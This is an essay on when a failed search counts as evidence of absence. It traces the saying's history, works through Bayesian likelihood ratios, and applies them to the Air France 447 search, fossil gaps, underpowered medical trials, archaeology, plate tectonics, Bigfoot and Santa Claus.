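# Absence of evidence as evidence of absence: the cases of Bigfoot and Saint Nicholas

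## The saying, the two test cases and the basic tools

Scientists, lawyers and philosophers often warn that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A thing may exist even though we have no sign of it, perhaps because nobody has looked or the signs have disappeared. Yet people routinely draw conclusions from missing evidence, often with great confidence. Most adults are sure that Bigfoot, a huge ape-like animal that some people believe lives in the forests of North America, does not exist. They are even surer that no living Saint Nicholas carries presents to children at night. But nobody has searched every forest or every mile of the Arctic, so either these adults are overconfident or the saying leaves something out.

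Some of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Absence of evidence means having no sign that a thing exists, whether or not anyone has looked. A failed search is the narrower case in which someone looked and found no sign. Evidence of absence is any observation that lowers the probability that the thing exists. The dispute is about when a failed search, or a mere lack of signs, counts as evidence of absence.

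### Where the saying comes from

Many people credit the saying to the American astronomer Carl Sagan, and some to the British astronomer Martin Rees, but it is older than both men. William Wright, a clergyman, used a shorter version in *The Empire of the Hittites* (1888), a paper read to a learned society in London. He was defending the Genesis story in which Abraham buys a burial cave from Hittites at Hebron, in southern Palestine. Critics objected that ancient inscriptions hardly mention Hittites so far south, and Wright answered that "the absence of evidence is not evidence".

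His reason was that the Egyptian armies never went to Hebron. They marched up the Syrian coast and turned inland to Megiddo and Kadesh, where they met the Hittites, and the Egyptian inscriptions record what happened on those campaigns. The inscriptions would therefore contain nothing about Hittites at Hebron, whether or not any lived there.

Two pages later Wright reasoned the other way. The Hittites had held off Egypt and Assyria for centuries, and both enemies covered their monuments with writing. He thought it hardly conceivable that such a people had left no records of their own unless they could not write, and the treaty they had sent Egypt on a silver tablet showed that they could. So he expected to find Hittite remains in Hittite country. In November 1872 he had set out from Damascus to secure some carved inscriptions at Hamah, in Syria, which he then identified as Hittite. He explained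 the remaining gaps by saying that nobody had explored the country carefully and that invaders had been wrecking it for 2,500 years. That may well have been true, but people defending a failing claim often offer the same kind of explanation, so it needs independent support.

The full saying appeared in 1895, during a dispute among geologists about ancient ice. In *completing "absence of evidence..."*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Stephen Goranson (2014) gave two printed examples from that year. In an August paper, the geologist W. J. Sollas complained of people who "treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence". In December, Thomas Sheppard quoted the full saying and credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell.

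Sheppard was replying to Henry Howorth, as Matthew Brewer explains in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*. Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates brought certain foreign boulders to England as ships' anchors. If a great glacier had carried them, he asked, where was its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its furthest edge? Sheppard replied that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that an ice sheet could have existed even without one.

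Sources disagree about who first used the saying, partly because it is unclear whether Wright's shortened version counts. Brewer treats Sheppard's sentence as the earliest known use and lists Wright and an 1891 text by Housman as earlier statements of the distinction behind it. Other accounts start with Wright. Sheppard attributed the remark to Bell without saying where he made it, so Bell may have used it earlier. Sagan used the saying much later, in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), and he and Ann Druyan made it famous in the 1990s by including it in a list of common fallacies in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

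### Bell and the missing sea

Bell did not treat his own saying as a rule. He was trying to explain how a bed of clay full of sea shells came to lie about 500 feet above sea level at Clava, in the Scottish Highlands. Some people thought the sea had once covered the land to that height. Bell thought an ice sheet had carried the clay up from an old sea bed.

In 1897, as Brewer recounts, Bell argued against the high sea because the traces it should have left were missing. He reasoned that a sea at that level should have marked innumerable places all over the country. One kind of trace might be missing at a given spot, but others "are sure to be found, if the sea has really been there". His opponents could point to a few supposed traces, but Bell thought these were so few and so oddly scattered that something else must have produced them. The second part of *The “Great Submergence” Again*, which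 he published that year, added positive grounds for ice as the explanation, namely that it had worked over the whole district and that its path had crossed a former sea bottom.

He had set out the reasoning more fully in the *Geological Magazine* for August 1895, four months before Sheppard quoted him. A sea that slowly rose and fell would have passed each level twice, so its deposits had "a double chance of being left". The sea would also have flowed into hundreds of small side valleys. His main opponent, Geikie, had himself written that a later ice sheet tended to slide over such valleys without scouring them out.

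Geikie argued in defence that a second glaciation had swept the marine deposits away. Bell answered that at Clava itself the later ice had laid more than 40 feet of clay on top of some 36 feet of older sand and clay without removing them. He added that near Loch Lomond a glacier had picked up sea shells and dropped plenty of them within a few miles of the loch. He asked how ice that behaved like this could have cleared every shell out of every bay and ravine in the country.

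Brewer remarks that Bell here violated the saying credited to him. That is fair if the saying allows no exceptions, but Bell's practice was sensible. A moraine is a single trace, and an ice sheet might have existed without leaving one that anybody could find. The high sea should have left many traces, a good number of them in sheltered places, and Bell had examined the most obvious other explanation for their absence. Wright's Hebron is at the opposite extreme from the high sea, because the Egyptian records would be blank in either case.

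### The argument from ignorance

Sagan aimed the saying at arguments from ignorance, which are cruder than Bell's reasoning. Such an argument concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it true, or true because nobody has shown it false. The name probably goes back to the philosopher John Locke in 1690. One of Sagan's examples is a person who believes in UFOs because nobody has convincingly ruled out their visits.

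Logic textbooks class this as a fallacy because the premise is about what people have proved, the conclusion is about the world, and nothing connects the two. For example, if nobody has visited a remote valley, nobody has shown that wolves live there or that they don't. The argument would let us conclude both that the valley has no wolves and that it has some, so our ignorance supports neither conclusion.

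A lack of evidence means more once somebody has looked for it. Deborah Brown and Brian Key's *You look but do not find* (2019) describes a person who thinks the keys may be on the bookshelf, looks there, and sees only books. The person naturally concludes that the keys are not there. This conclusion depends on a premise that people rarely state, that keys on the shelf would have been visible. Textbooks allow similar reasoning in drug testing. If trials of a new drug turn up no harmful effects, that is some reason to think it safe, because a harmful drug would probably have done visible harm in the trials.

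Courts acquit a defendant whose guilt the prosecution has not proved, which can look like another exception. They do so largely for a moral reason, since many legal systems hold that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Such an acquittal need not mean that the court thinks the defendant is innocent.

The lack of proof that Bigfoot exists is a poor reason for disbelief. A much better reason would be that people have searched in ways that would very likely have found it if it existed, but somebody has to show that they have, which requires knowing what the animal is supposed to be like.

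### What believers claim about Bigfoot and Saint Nicholas

Witnesses describe Bigfoot, or Sasquatch, as a muscular, hairy creature that walks upright. Most put its height at six to nine feet, though a few say ten to fifteen. The largest footprints attributed to it are about 24 inches long and 8 inches wide. Reports centre on the Pacific Northwest, but people from Alaska to Florida have local names for similar creatures. Most witnesses report a lone animal, and some report family groups. The reports don't show how many there are in total, but a species cannot last for generations as one animal, so the claim has to be about a breeding population.

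Indigenous peoples told stories of hairy giants and wild people long before newspapers reported them, and a teacher named J. W. Burns popularised the name Sasquatch in Canada in 1929. Modern reports under the name Bigfoot date from 1958, when Jerry Crew, a bulldozer operator, found a series of huge footprints in northern California and the *Humboldt Times* adopted the work crew's nickname for whatever had made them. Crew worked for Ray Wallace's construction company. After Wallace died in 2002, his son revealed that Wallace had owned a set of large carved wooden feet. This casts doubt on the 1958 footprints but leaves open whether there is an animal behind any of the other reports.

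Many Indigenous groups in the Pacific Northwest believe in an elusive guardian spirit of the forest, and some connect it with Bigfoot. A spirit need not leave bones or droppings, so searching the woods for them reveals little about it. The test case here is Bigfoot as an animal, a large living primate unknown to zoology.

The name Saint Nicholas can also refer to either of two figures, one historical and one said to be alive today. The bishop is Nicholas of Myra, who, according to tradition, lived in the fourth century in what is now southern Turkey. The gift-bringer is the magical Saint Nicholas, or Santa Claus, who children are told delivers presents every winter.

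The bishop, if he lived, died some sixteen centuries ago. Evidence for him has to come from surviving writings and remains, and a real bishop might have left very little. The gift-bringer would visit a great many houses every year, and adults there could notice whether presents arrived that nobody had bought. Answering one question does not settle the other, because the bishop may have lived even if no gift-bringer exists now, and parents would learn nothing new about who fills the stockings if he turned out to be a legend.

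### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

All these cases depend on how probable the evidence, or its absence, would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, uses those probabilities to revise a degree of belief. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after counting it.

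The blog post *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005) defines the basic probabilities. Suppose a claim X has prior probability p, and somebody looks for a certain kind of evidence. The chance of finding it is q if X is true and q′ if X is false. Before the search there are four possibilities, since X may be true or false and the evidence may or may not turn up. The probability that X is true and the evidence turns up is p × q, and the probability that X is false and the evidence turns up is (1 − p) × q′.

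Now suppose that it does turn up. Only those two possibilities are left, and dividing one by the other gives the new odds on X:

posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × q/q′

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so p/(1 − p) is the prior odds. The other factor, q/q′, is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

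Bear tracks in snow can serve as an example, with invented numbers. A woman wakes in a cabin in bear country and wonders whether a bear crossed the clearing overnight. From past experience she puts the chance at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Then she sees large, blurred prints in the fresh snow. The chance of such prints is about 90 percent if a bear crossed and perhaps 3 percent if none did, since a big dog could have left them or the sun could have widened someone's boot prints. The likelihood ratio is 90/3, or 30. Multiplying the prior odds by 30 gives posterior odds of 30 to 19, so the probability of a bear rises from 5 percent to about 61 percent.

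Suppose the same prints were on an island where nobody has ever recorded a bear, and her prior was 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio would still be 30, but the posterior would be only about 0.3 percent, so she should suspect a dog. Two people who start from different priors can agree completely on how strong a footprint is as evidence and still disagree about what made it.

The strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, and people easily forget the denominator. Prints that look exactly like a bear's are no evidence of a bear if the neighbour's dog leaves the same prints just as often, because the ratio is then 1 and the odds don't change. Likewise, if prints would raise the probability of a bear, unbroken snow must lower it, as one can prove from the same four possibilities, and the amount depends on the ratio. The Egyptian inscriptions were about equally likely to omit Hebron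 whether or not Hittites lived there, so the ratio was close to 1 and Wright could dismiss the omission. If Bell was right about how many traces a high sea would leave, their absence was very improbable on his opponents' theory and unsurprising on his own, so the ratio for the high sea was far below 1.

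## What probability theory says about a failed search

Someone lying in bed under a tin roof who hears no drumming can safely conclude that it isn't raining, but hearing nothing from Jupiter doesn't tell them whether a storm is blowing there. The philosopher Douglas Walton attributed this difference to a premise that people usually leave unstated. His *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) examines when such arguments are reasonable and when they are fallacious. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out the two premises that matter.

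For the person under the roof, the unstated premise is "if it were raining, I would have evidence of it". Since the person has no such evidence, it follows by ordinary logic that there is no rain. For Jupiter, the premise is "if there were a storm, I would not have evidence of it". The person should then expect to have no evidence during a storm, so the lack of evidence cannot count against one.

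Usually neither premise is strictly true. A fine drizzle might make too little noise, or the listener might have dozed through a shower. A more accurate premise is "I would probably have heard it", and how strongly it supports the conclusion depends on how probable that is.

### Why a failed search must count for something

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a given search would find a sign of the thing if it existed. Let f be the chance of a false alarm, in which the search turns up an apparent sign although the thing does not exist. (These are the q and q′ of the formula for posterior odds.)

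Finding a sign supports the thing's existence only if d is larger than f. The chance of finding nothing is 1 − d if the thing exists and 1 − f if it does not. If d is larger than f, then 1 − d must be smaller than 1 − f. The likelihood ratio of a failed search is therefore below 1:

(1 − d)/(1 − f) < 1

So the odds on existence fall. The proof works for any subject, and for any prior between 0 and 1.

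The example of the bear in the snow leads to the same result in another way. On the earlier figures, the chance that the woman in the cabin will see prints when she looks out is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.35 percent. If she sees them, her probability of a bear rises from 5 percent to about 61 percent. If she sees unbroken snow, it falls to about 0.5 percent. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these two probabilities average exactly 5 percent, her starting probability. Because the average must equal the starting probability, if one outcome would raise it, the other must lower it. The fall is smaller than the rise because prints are unlikely. A 7 percent chance of a rise of 56 points balances a 93 percent chance of a fall of about 4.5 points.

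Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", because any test that might support a claim must also risk counting against it. People break the principle surprisingly often. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, took an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In early 1942, as the United States moved towards interning Japanese Americans, the California official Earl Warren admitted that there had been no sabotage. He called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that a secret organisation, a "fifth column", was waiting to act. Yudkowsky grants that a fifth column might well hold back for a while, but argues that a lack of sabotage is even more likely if no fifth column exists.

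Some readers thought this was unfair to Warren, and one worked out a defence. Suppose there are three equally probable possibilities: an organised fifth column that would wait, a disorganised one that would commit small attacks straight away, and none at all. A few months without sabotage practically rule out the disorganised one, so the probability of each of the other two rises from a third to a half. The organised conspiracy that Warren feared has become more probable, but the probability of a fifth column of any kind has dropped from two thirds to a half, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The defence also commits Warren to treating scattered acts of sabotage as evidence against an organised conspiracy, and it is hard to believe he would have done so.

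### When the rule applies

Yudkowsky's "always" needs limits, and Stephens states three conditions. The person must be uncertain, because no evidence can change the belief of someone who gives the claim a probability of 1. The sign must be evidence for the claim, which means d is larger than f. The person must also take account of everything else they know.

To show why the last condition matters, Stephens imagines that the woman shares the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. If the friend covers every track, the snow will be smooth in the morning whether or not a bear came by, so the woman can't learn anything about bears from smooth snow. Someone who forgot about the friend would wrongly take it as a sign that no bear had come.

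Not looking has the same effect. If the woman keeps the curtains closed, she has no chance of seeing prints, whether or not there is a bear. Both d and f are then zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. For the same reason, Stephens argues, a lack of reported side effects is no reason to think a drug even slightly safer if nobody checked for them. He therefore uses "absence of evidence" to mean only a failed search.

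A lack of evidence can count against a claim even when nobody has searched, because some signs would reach us anyway. Nobody searches town centres for elephants, but we would soon hear about one if it were there. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely it is that a sign would have reached us by now, through a search or by accident, if the claim were true.

Stephens applies his conditions to Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who used the saying in June 2002 when reporters asked about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Inspectors had searched, and they were more likely to find things like suspicious buildings if the weapons existed, so Stephens concludes that their failure was evidence that the weapons did not exist. Rumsfeld could have answered that a government hiding its weapons is like the friend who covers the tracks. But only perfect concealment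 would cancel the evidence completely. Suppose the friend covers any large prints only half the time. The woman's chance of seeing prints is then 45 percent with a bear and 1.5 percent without one, and smooth snow still lowers her probability of a bear from 5 percent to about 2.9 percent.

### How much a failed search counts

As Stephens points out, the proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. The size depends mostly on the detection probability, d. If false alarms are impossible, f is zero and a failed search multiplies the odds of existence by 1 − d.

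| Detection probability d | Odds multiplied by | Probability after failure, starting from 50% | Probability after failure, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 49.7% | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a thing exists. If it does exist, a search has a 90 percent chance of finding it. When that search fails, the probability that the thing exists falls to 9 percent. If the search had only a 1 percent chance of finding it, the probability would barely change, falling to 49.7 percent. As with the prints, the prior matters too. Someone who began at 90 percent should still think the thing probably exists after the failure of a search that had a 50 percent chance of finding it.

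Many weak searches can together provide strong evidence of absence. Suppose that sixty expeditions look for a large animal in a mountain range, and that each has a 5 percent chance of finding it if it lives there. If the probability that it lives there starts at 50 percent, one failure lowers it only to 48.7 percent. But suppose the searches are independent, meaning that if the animal is present, one failure does not make the next more likely. Sixty failures then multiply the odds by 0.95 to the power of 60, which is about 0.046, and the probability falls from 50 percent to 4.4 percent.

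Real searches are seldom so independent, because searchers copy one another's maps, methods and mistakes. Suppose that, if the animal exists, there is a 10 percent chance that all sixty expeditions looked in the wrong place and so were certain to fail. In the other 90 percent of cases, the chance of sixty failures is still 0.046. The combined factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.046, or about 0.14, three times as large as before. No number of additional expeditions of the same kind can bring it below 0.1.

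If the animal does exist, the sixty failures have raised the chance that everyone looked in the wrong place from 10 percent to about 71 percent (0.1 divided by 0.14). A sixty-first expedition to the same valleys would therefore be nearly useless, but one that drops the shared assumption about where to look could do far more.

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone et al., 2014) describes how ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders for 31 days, until the batteries should have run out, and heard nothing. Other teams then scanned the sea bed with sonar and failed too. In July 2010 the French investigators asked Stone and colleagues to map where the wreck might be, using all the available information, including the earlier failures. Searchers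 found the wreck on 3 April 2011.

Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that the acoustic search seems to have covered the crash site but missed the wreck because the beacons had failed. Listening for longer, or with more ships, would not have helped. Welsh adds that later searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched.

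The silence justified lowering the probability of that area but not ruling it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ships had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon and that there was an 80 percent chance the beacons worked. The detection probability would be 0.72, so silence would multiply the odds on the area by 0.28. Someone who assumed the beacons worked would multiply the odds by 0.1. Stone recalls in his *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that he gave the investigators two maps, one assuming that the beacons had worked and one assuming that they had failed. He also remarks that the ships would very probably have heard working beacons, in which case nobody would have needed his team. The need for his team was therefore a hint that the beacons had failed.

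### Fossils that nobody found

Detection probabilities are often far lower than this. The philosopher Elliott Sober studied an extreme case, the search for fossils of creatures intermediate in form between two living species. Biologists want to know whether the two species share an ancestor. If they do, and evolution was gradual, intermediates must once have existed. If the species have separate origins, intermediates might still have existed, with probability s. Let d be the probability that an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate if one existed.

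If the species share an ancestor, the chance of a find is d. If they don't, it is s × d, because the creature has to have existed and the expedition has to find it. The likelihood ratio in favour of common ancestry is

d/(s × d) = 1/s

The detection probability cancels out. If s is 0.1, a find multiplies the odds on common ancestry by ten, however rare fossils are.

When the expedition comes home with nothing, the detection probability does not cancel. The chance of failure is 1 − d with a common ancestor and 1 − sd without one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of separate ancestry is

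(1 − sd)/(1 − d)

With s at 0.1 and d at 0.01, this comes to about 1.009. The failure favours separate ancestry, but it changes the odds by less than 1 percent, because an expedition with so little chance of success will almost certainly fail whichever theory is true. One find would outweigh about 250 independent failures of this kind. The rarity of fossils makes a find improbable on both theories, but it reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

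The model assumes that an intermediate creature, if it existed, would be equally easy to find on either theory. Sober acknowledges that this is only roughly right, since common ancestry would probably mean more such creatures and so more chances of a fossil. Correcting for this does not affect the main result.

Sober concluded that the old saying is false but often harmless, because people commonly speak of a very small difference as no difference. That seems right for fossils, but it doesn't hold for every failed search. As d rises, a failure becomes stronger evidence, while the strength of a find stays the same. In this model, a failure is stronger evidence than a find once d exceeds 1/(1 + s). If s is 0.5 and d is 0.8, for instance, a find doubles the odds on common ancestry, while a failure triples the odds on separate ancestry.

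### Small medical trials and "no evidence"

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial is too small. By convention, they call a difference between two treatments statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Altman and Bland (1995) argue in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that a trial without a significant result usually hasn't shown that the treatments work equally well, although researchers often call it "negative" as if it had.

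One of their examples compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. A trial of that size had a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result if there was a difference large enough to matter to patients and, by the usual convention, the same chance if there was no difference at all. So d and f were both about 0.05, and the likelihood ratio of a non-significant result was 0.95/0.95, or 1. The non-significant result was therefore no evidence for or against such a difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates.

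The trial was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 that had found no significant difference between treatments. Only 30 percent of them were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference. A non-significant result from a trial that met this standard would be evidence against such a difference, because it would multiply the odds of one by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11.

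The sixty expeditions added up to evidence of absence, but many small negative trials may not. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is an example. Only five of 24 trials of this kind of treatment after heart attacks found a significant benefit, yet when researchers combined all 24, deaths were 22 percent lower among treated patients. Altman and Bland say that doctors took a long time to appreciate the drug's value because most of the individual trials had not found a significant benefit.

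The doctors mistakenly treated "not significant" as "found nothing". An expedition that sees no animal has little more to report, but a trial that misses the significance threshold has still measured an effect, and many small measurements in the same direction can together be strong evidence. Even a count of the significant results should have made people suspicious, because if the treatment had done nothing, about one of the 24 trials should have reached significance by chance, and five did.

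Researchers still make this mistake. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, discuss large projects that repeated published experiments and counted a replication as successful when both the original and the repeat were non-significant. They point out that scientists can almost always meet this criterion by making their samples small enough. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that the usual significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, and recommends methods that can also support it. One of these is the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predicted all the data. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* applies it to fertility trials with negative results. On the scale used there, a factor near 1 means that the trial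 was inconclusive, and a factor below one third counts as evidence that the treatment does not work.

Officials and journalists blur the same distinction when they say there is "no evidence" for something. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty Is as Hard as Breaking Any* (2021), complains that science communicators use the phrase both for very plausible claims that nobody has checked yet and for claims that researchers have solid evidence are false. Altman and Bland advise readers who see the phrase to ask first whether there is any information at all, and then how large an effect the data would still allow.

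Their examples from 1995 included the possible transmission of BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. Seven months later the British government announced that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for a new and fatal brain disease in people. Anyone who had taken "no evidence" to mean "no risk" had been badly misled. The lack of evidence in 1995 did not prove that beef was dangerous either. But a government may have to act before the evidence arrives, and then the harm each possible mistake would do matters as well as the probabilities. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* similarly argues that some arguments from ignorance are good even where nobody can say "if it were true, we would know".

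### Is a failed search objective evidence?

All these calculations require a value for d, and Strevens doubts that scientists can agree on one. He accepts that a failed search is evidence of a sort, but he proposes reading the saying to mean that such a search is not *objective* evidence. He calls evidence objective, roughly, when informed people agree on the probabilities involved.

Consider again the chance of missing a fossil if the creature existed. It depends on where the creature lived, how it behaved, what ate it, how its remains might have turned to stone and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Each of these requires an auxiliary assumption, a further belief that people need before a claim predicts any observation. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the competing sets of assumptions, then

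P(find | creature existed) = P(find | creature existed and a₁) × P(a₁) + P(find | creature existed and a₂) × P(a₂) + …

Scientists who give the assumptions different weights will get different detection probabilities. They will all agree that a failed search is evidence against the creature's existence, but Strevens thinks this is worth little unless they also agree on how strong the evidence is. One scientist may conclude that the creature probably never existed, and another that nobody has looked nearly hard enough.

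A find does not have this weakness, because nobody can dig up a fossil of a creature that never existed. A fossil proves the creature existed whether the chance of finding it was one in ten or one in a million. When the question is common ancestry, the disputed detection probability cancels out, as it did in Sober's model. Strevens therefore has a principled reason for treating finds and failed searches differently.

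He also recognizes that, on this view, fruitless searching would never count as scientific evidence that something does not exist unless searchers had explored every possible place. He says he is interpreting the saying, not defending it, and admits that the view may "go a little too far".

Scientists can draw useful conclusions from a failed search without agreeing on its exact detection probability. Suppose one expert puts that probability at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.95. After the search fails, the first would multiply the odds that the thing exists by 0.4 and the second by 0.05, so both would cut them by more than half. Now suppose sixty independent searches fail, and one expert gave each a 5 percent chance of detection while the other gave each 20 percent. The combined factors are 0.046 and about 0.0000015, and either is small enough that someone who began near even odds should now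 disbelieve. Researchers can sometimes measure the detection probability by hiding known objects and counting how many the searchers find.

Stone replies with an example from his own field, arguing that the search for Flight 447 needed personal judgements of probability. The US Coast Guard uses a program based on the same kind of reasoning every day to plan searches for people and boats lost at sea. A rule that excluded such judgements from science would exclude some very successful searches. Strevens's objection is still strong where the lowest reasonable value of d is close to zero, as it may be for a rare creature that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. It is also harder to answer when experts disagree about whether sixty searches share a mistake.

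### Buried towns and missing rocks

Archaeologists regularly draw conclusions from the absence of finds, and Efraim Wallach has argued that they are often right to. He holds that such reasoning is plausible only when the evidence is highly expected, a condition he thinks most sciences rarely meet. Archaeology meets it because people leave behind a lot of rubbish and much of it lasts. By one estimate, early humans each made 10 to 100 stone tools a year, and a survey in the central Sahara found an average of 75 artefacts per square metre.

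In the 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell in Palestine, which scholars generally identified with Ai, a city that Joshua's army destroys in the Bible. She found plenty from earlier and later periods but almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, when the conquest would have taken place. Many scholars concluded that the conquest had not happened. Some thirty years later Joseph Callaway dug there again with the same result. He also tested several other places that might have been Ai, and none showed signs of people living there in the relevant period. A few stray pieces of pottery did date from that period, but people and erosion move broken pots, and a town would have left far more.

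Wallach adapts Sober's formula to such digs. Let s now be the chance that a stray object from the period lies in the ground although nobody lived there, and suppose it is 0.1. If a careful excavation has an 80 percent chance of finding an object that is there, failure multiplies the odds that the site was uninhabited by 4.6. If people walk across the surface looking for pottery, with a 20 percent chance of success, failure multiplies those odds by only about 1.2. In reply to Strevens, Wallach also points out that archaeologists broadly agree that settled people leave abundant and durable traces, so few auxiliary assumptions could explain finding nothing at all where people had settled.

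Wallach recognises that the argument applies only locally. Nomads may leave almost nothing, and cloth and papyrus usually rot. Finding nothing at one site is also weak evidence about a whole continent. For years many archaeologists thought nobody had reached the Americas before about 13,500 years ago, partly because site after site had produced nothing older. Later discoveries elsewhere have strongly challenged that view.

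His condition is too strict if we apply it to each search separately. None of the sixty independent expeditions was likely to succeed, but together they had a 95 percent chance. Failure is strong evidence only if the whole effort was very likely to have found something by now. For Bigfoot, we would need to know that probability for all the searches combined.

Matthew Brewer objects for a different reason. He thinks scientists are sometimes right to treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little hope of finding any. His example is the dispute over when plate tectonics began. In plate tectonics, great slabs of the Earth's crust move and slide beneath one another. Some rocks seem to form only when this happens. Blueschist, for example, needs the unusual pressure and temperature of a sinking slab. Geologists find the full set of these rocks only from the last billion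 years or so. Robert Stern, a geologist, infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began in that period. Others reply that older blueschist formed and later disappeared, or that the young Earth was too hot for moving plates to produce it.

The detection probability is hard to estimate because much can happen to a rock in a billion years. Brewer argues that treating the gap as evidence of absence is still worthwhile because it leads geologists to examine their auxiliary assumptions. To defend his inference, Stern had to show that the rocks would have survived. He argued that erosion affects the various kinds differently, so their abundances should not rise and fall together if erosion had been heavy, but they do. He also pointed out that signs of an earlier episode, nearly two billion years old, have survived. He reasoned that if rocks from before and after the gap survived, rocks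 from within it should have too. Critics can answer that some catastrophe might have destroyed all the kinds alike, or that conditions during the gap were unusually destructive, and either reply gives geologists something new to investigate.

Brewer is right that people often learn how strong the evidence from a failed search is only after somebody has drawn a bold conclusion from it. If Stern's arguments about whether the rocks would have survived are sound, they raise the detection probability and make the rocks' absence stronger evidence than it first appeared. But an assumption's usefulness for research is no extra reason to think it true. Assuming that the plates were already moving would be just as productive, since geologists would then have to find out what destroyed the rocks. Brewer answers that a degree of belief is a readiness to act as if something were true, so acting on the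 hypothesis is no more subjective than ordinary probability. But people can act on a hypothesis for reasons other than believing it. A geologist can test whether erosion destroys blueschist faster than other rocks without first believing that the plates once stood still.

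## Claims that are hard to test

Many failed searches have an explanation that people can investigate without first settling whether the thing exists. For example, when geologists fail to find an ancient rock, they can check how quickly rocks of that kind erode. The traces may have perished, just as most animals die without leaving a fossil, or the thing may be so rare or remote that searchers would probably miss it, like one wolf in a large forest. In these cases, facts about the world make the detection probability low.

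Sometimes the detection probability is low because someone has changed the claim. Suppose explorers look for the gift-bringer's workshop at the North Pole and find only ice, and a believer replies that the workshop is invisible. Without any new evidence about the Arctic or workshops, the believer has replaced a claim the explorers could test with one they can't.

An explanation proposed after a failure can still be reasonable. When ships heard nothing from Flight 447, one possible explanation was that its beacons had failed, and that seems to have been right. Beacons do sometimes fail, and engineers can estimate how often. The explanation also led to a new prediction, that sonar might find the wreck in waters where the ships had heard nothing. The claim that the workshop is invisible has no such support and leads to no new prediction.

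### The invisible workshop

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2007) that our failure to find Santa Claus's workshop at the North Pole is evidence that he does not exist. The philosopher Jimmy Licon thinks this is a poor argument. In *Santa Claus and the Problem of Evil*, he points out that someone with Santa's extraordinary powers might hide his workshop from even the most sophisticated methods of detection.

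A calculation with invented numbers shows how far each of them is right. Suppose that, before any search, someone gives a 9 percent chance to a gift-bringer with a detectable workshop, a 1 percent chance to one with an undetectable workshop, and a 90 percent chance to there being no gift-bringer. A thorough search of the Arctic would find a detectable workshop 99 times in 100 and would never give a false alarm. The search finds nothing.

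| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of finding nothing | Before × chance | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable gift-bringer | 9% | 0.01 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Undetectable gift-bringer | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| No gift-bringer | 90% | 1 | 90% | 98.8% |

The products add up to 91.09 percent, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that a gift-bringer of some kind exists has fallen from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. So Caplan is right that the failure is evidence, and in this example it is strong evidence. It doesn't settle the matter, as Licon says, but he sets the argument aside too quickly, because the probability fell this far even though the calculation allows for a disguise.

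About 92 percent of the remaining probability of existence belongs to the undetectable version. Its probability rose slightly, from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, because the search nearly eliminated a competing hypothesis. (The organised fifth column that Earl Warren feared became more probable in the same way.) Its odds against there being no gift-bringer are still 1 to 90, and more searches would not change them, so the probability of existence could never fall below about 1.1 percent.

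No search can refute the undetectable version, so how likely a person should think it is depends on its prior probability. Someone who gave it one chance in a million before a search should give it about the same chance afterwards. That prior can be based on what people know about reindeer, old men and buildings, none of which suggests that reindeer can fly or that a building can go undetected by every possible instrument. Philosophy Now's *Santa is Irrelevant* mentions a similar explanation of why children stop believing in Santa, which is that he comes to seem improbable as they learn more about the world.

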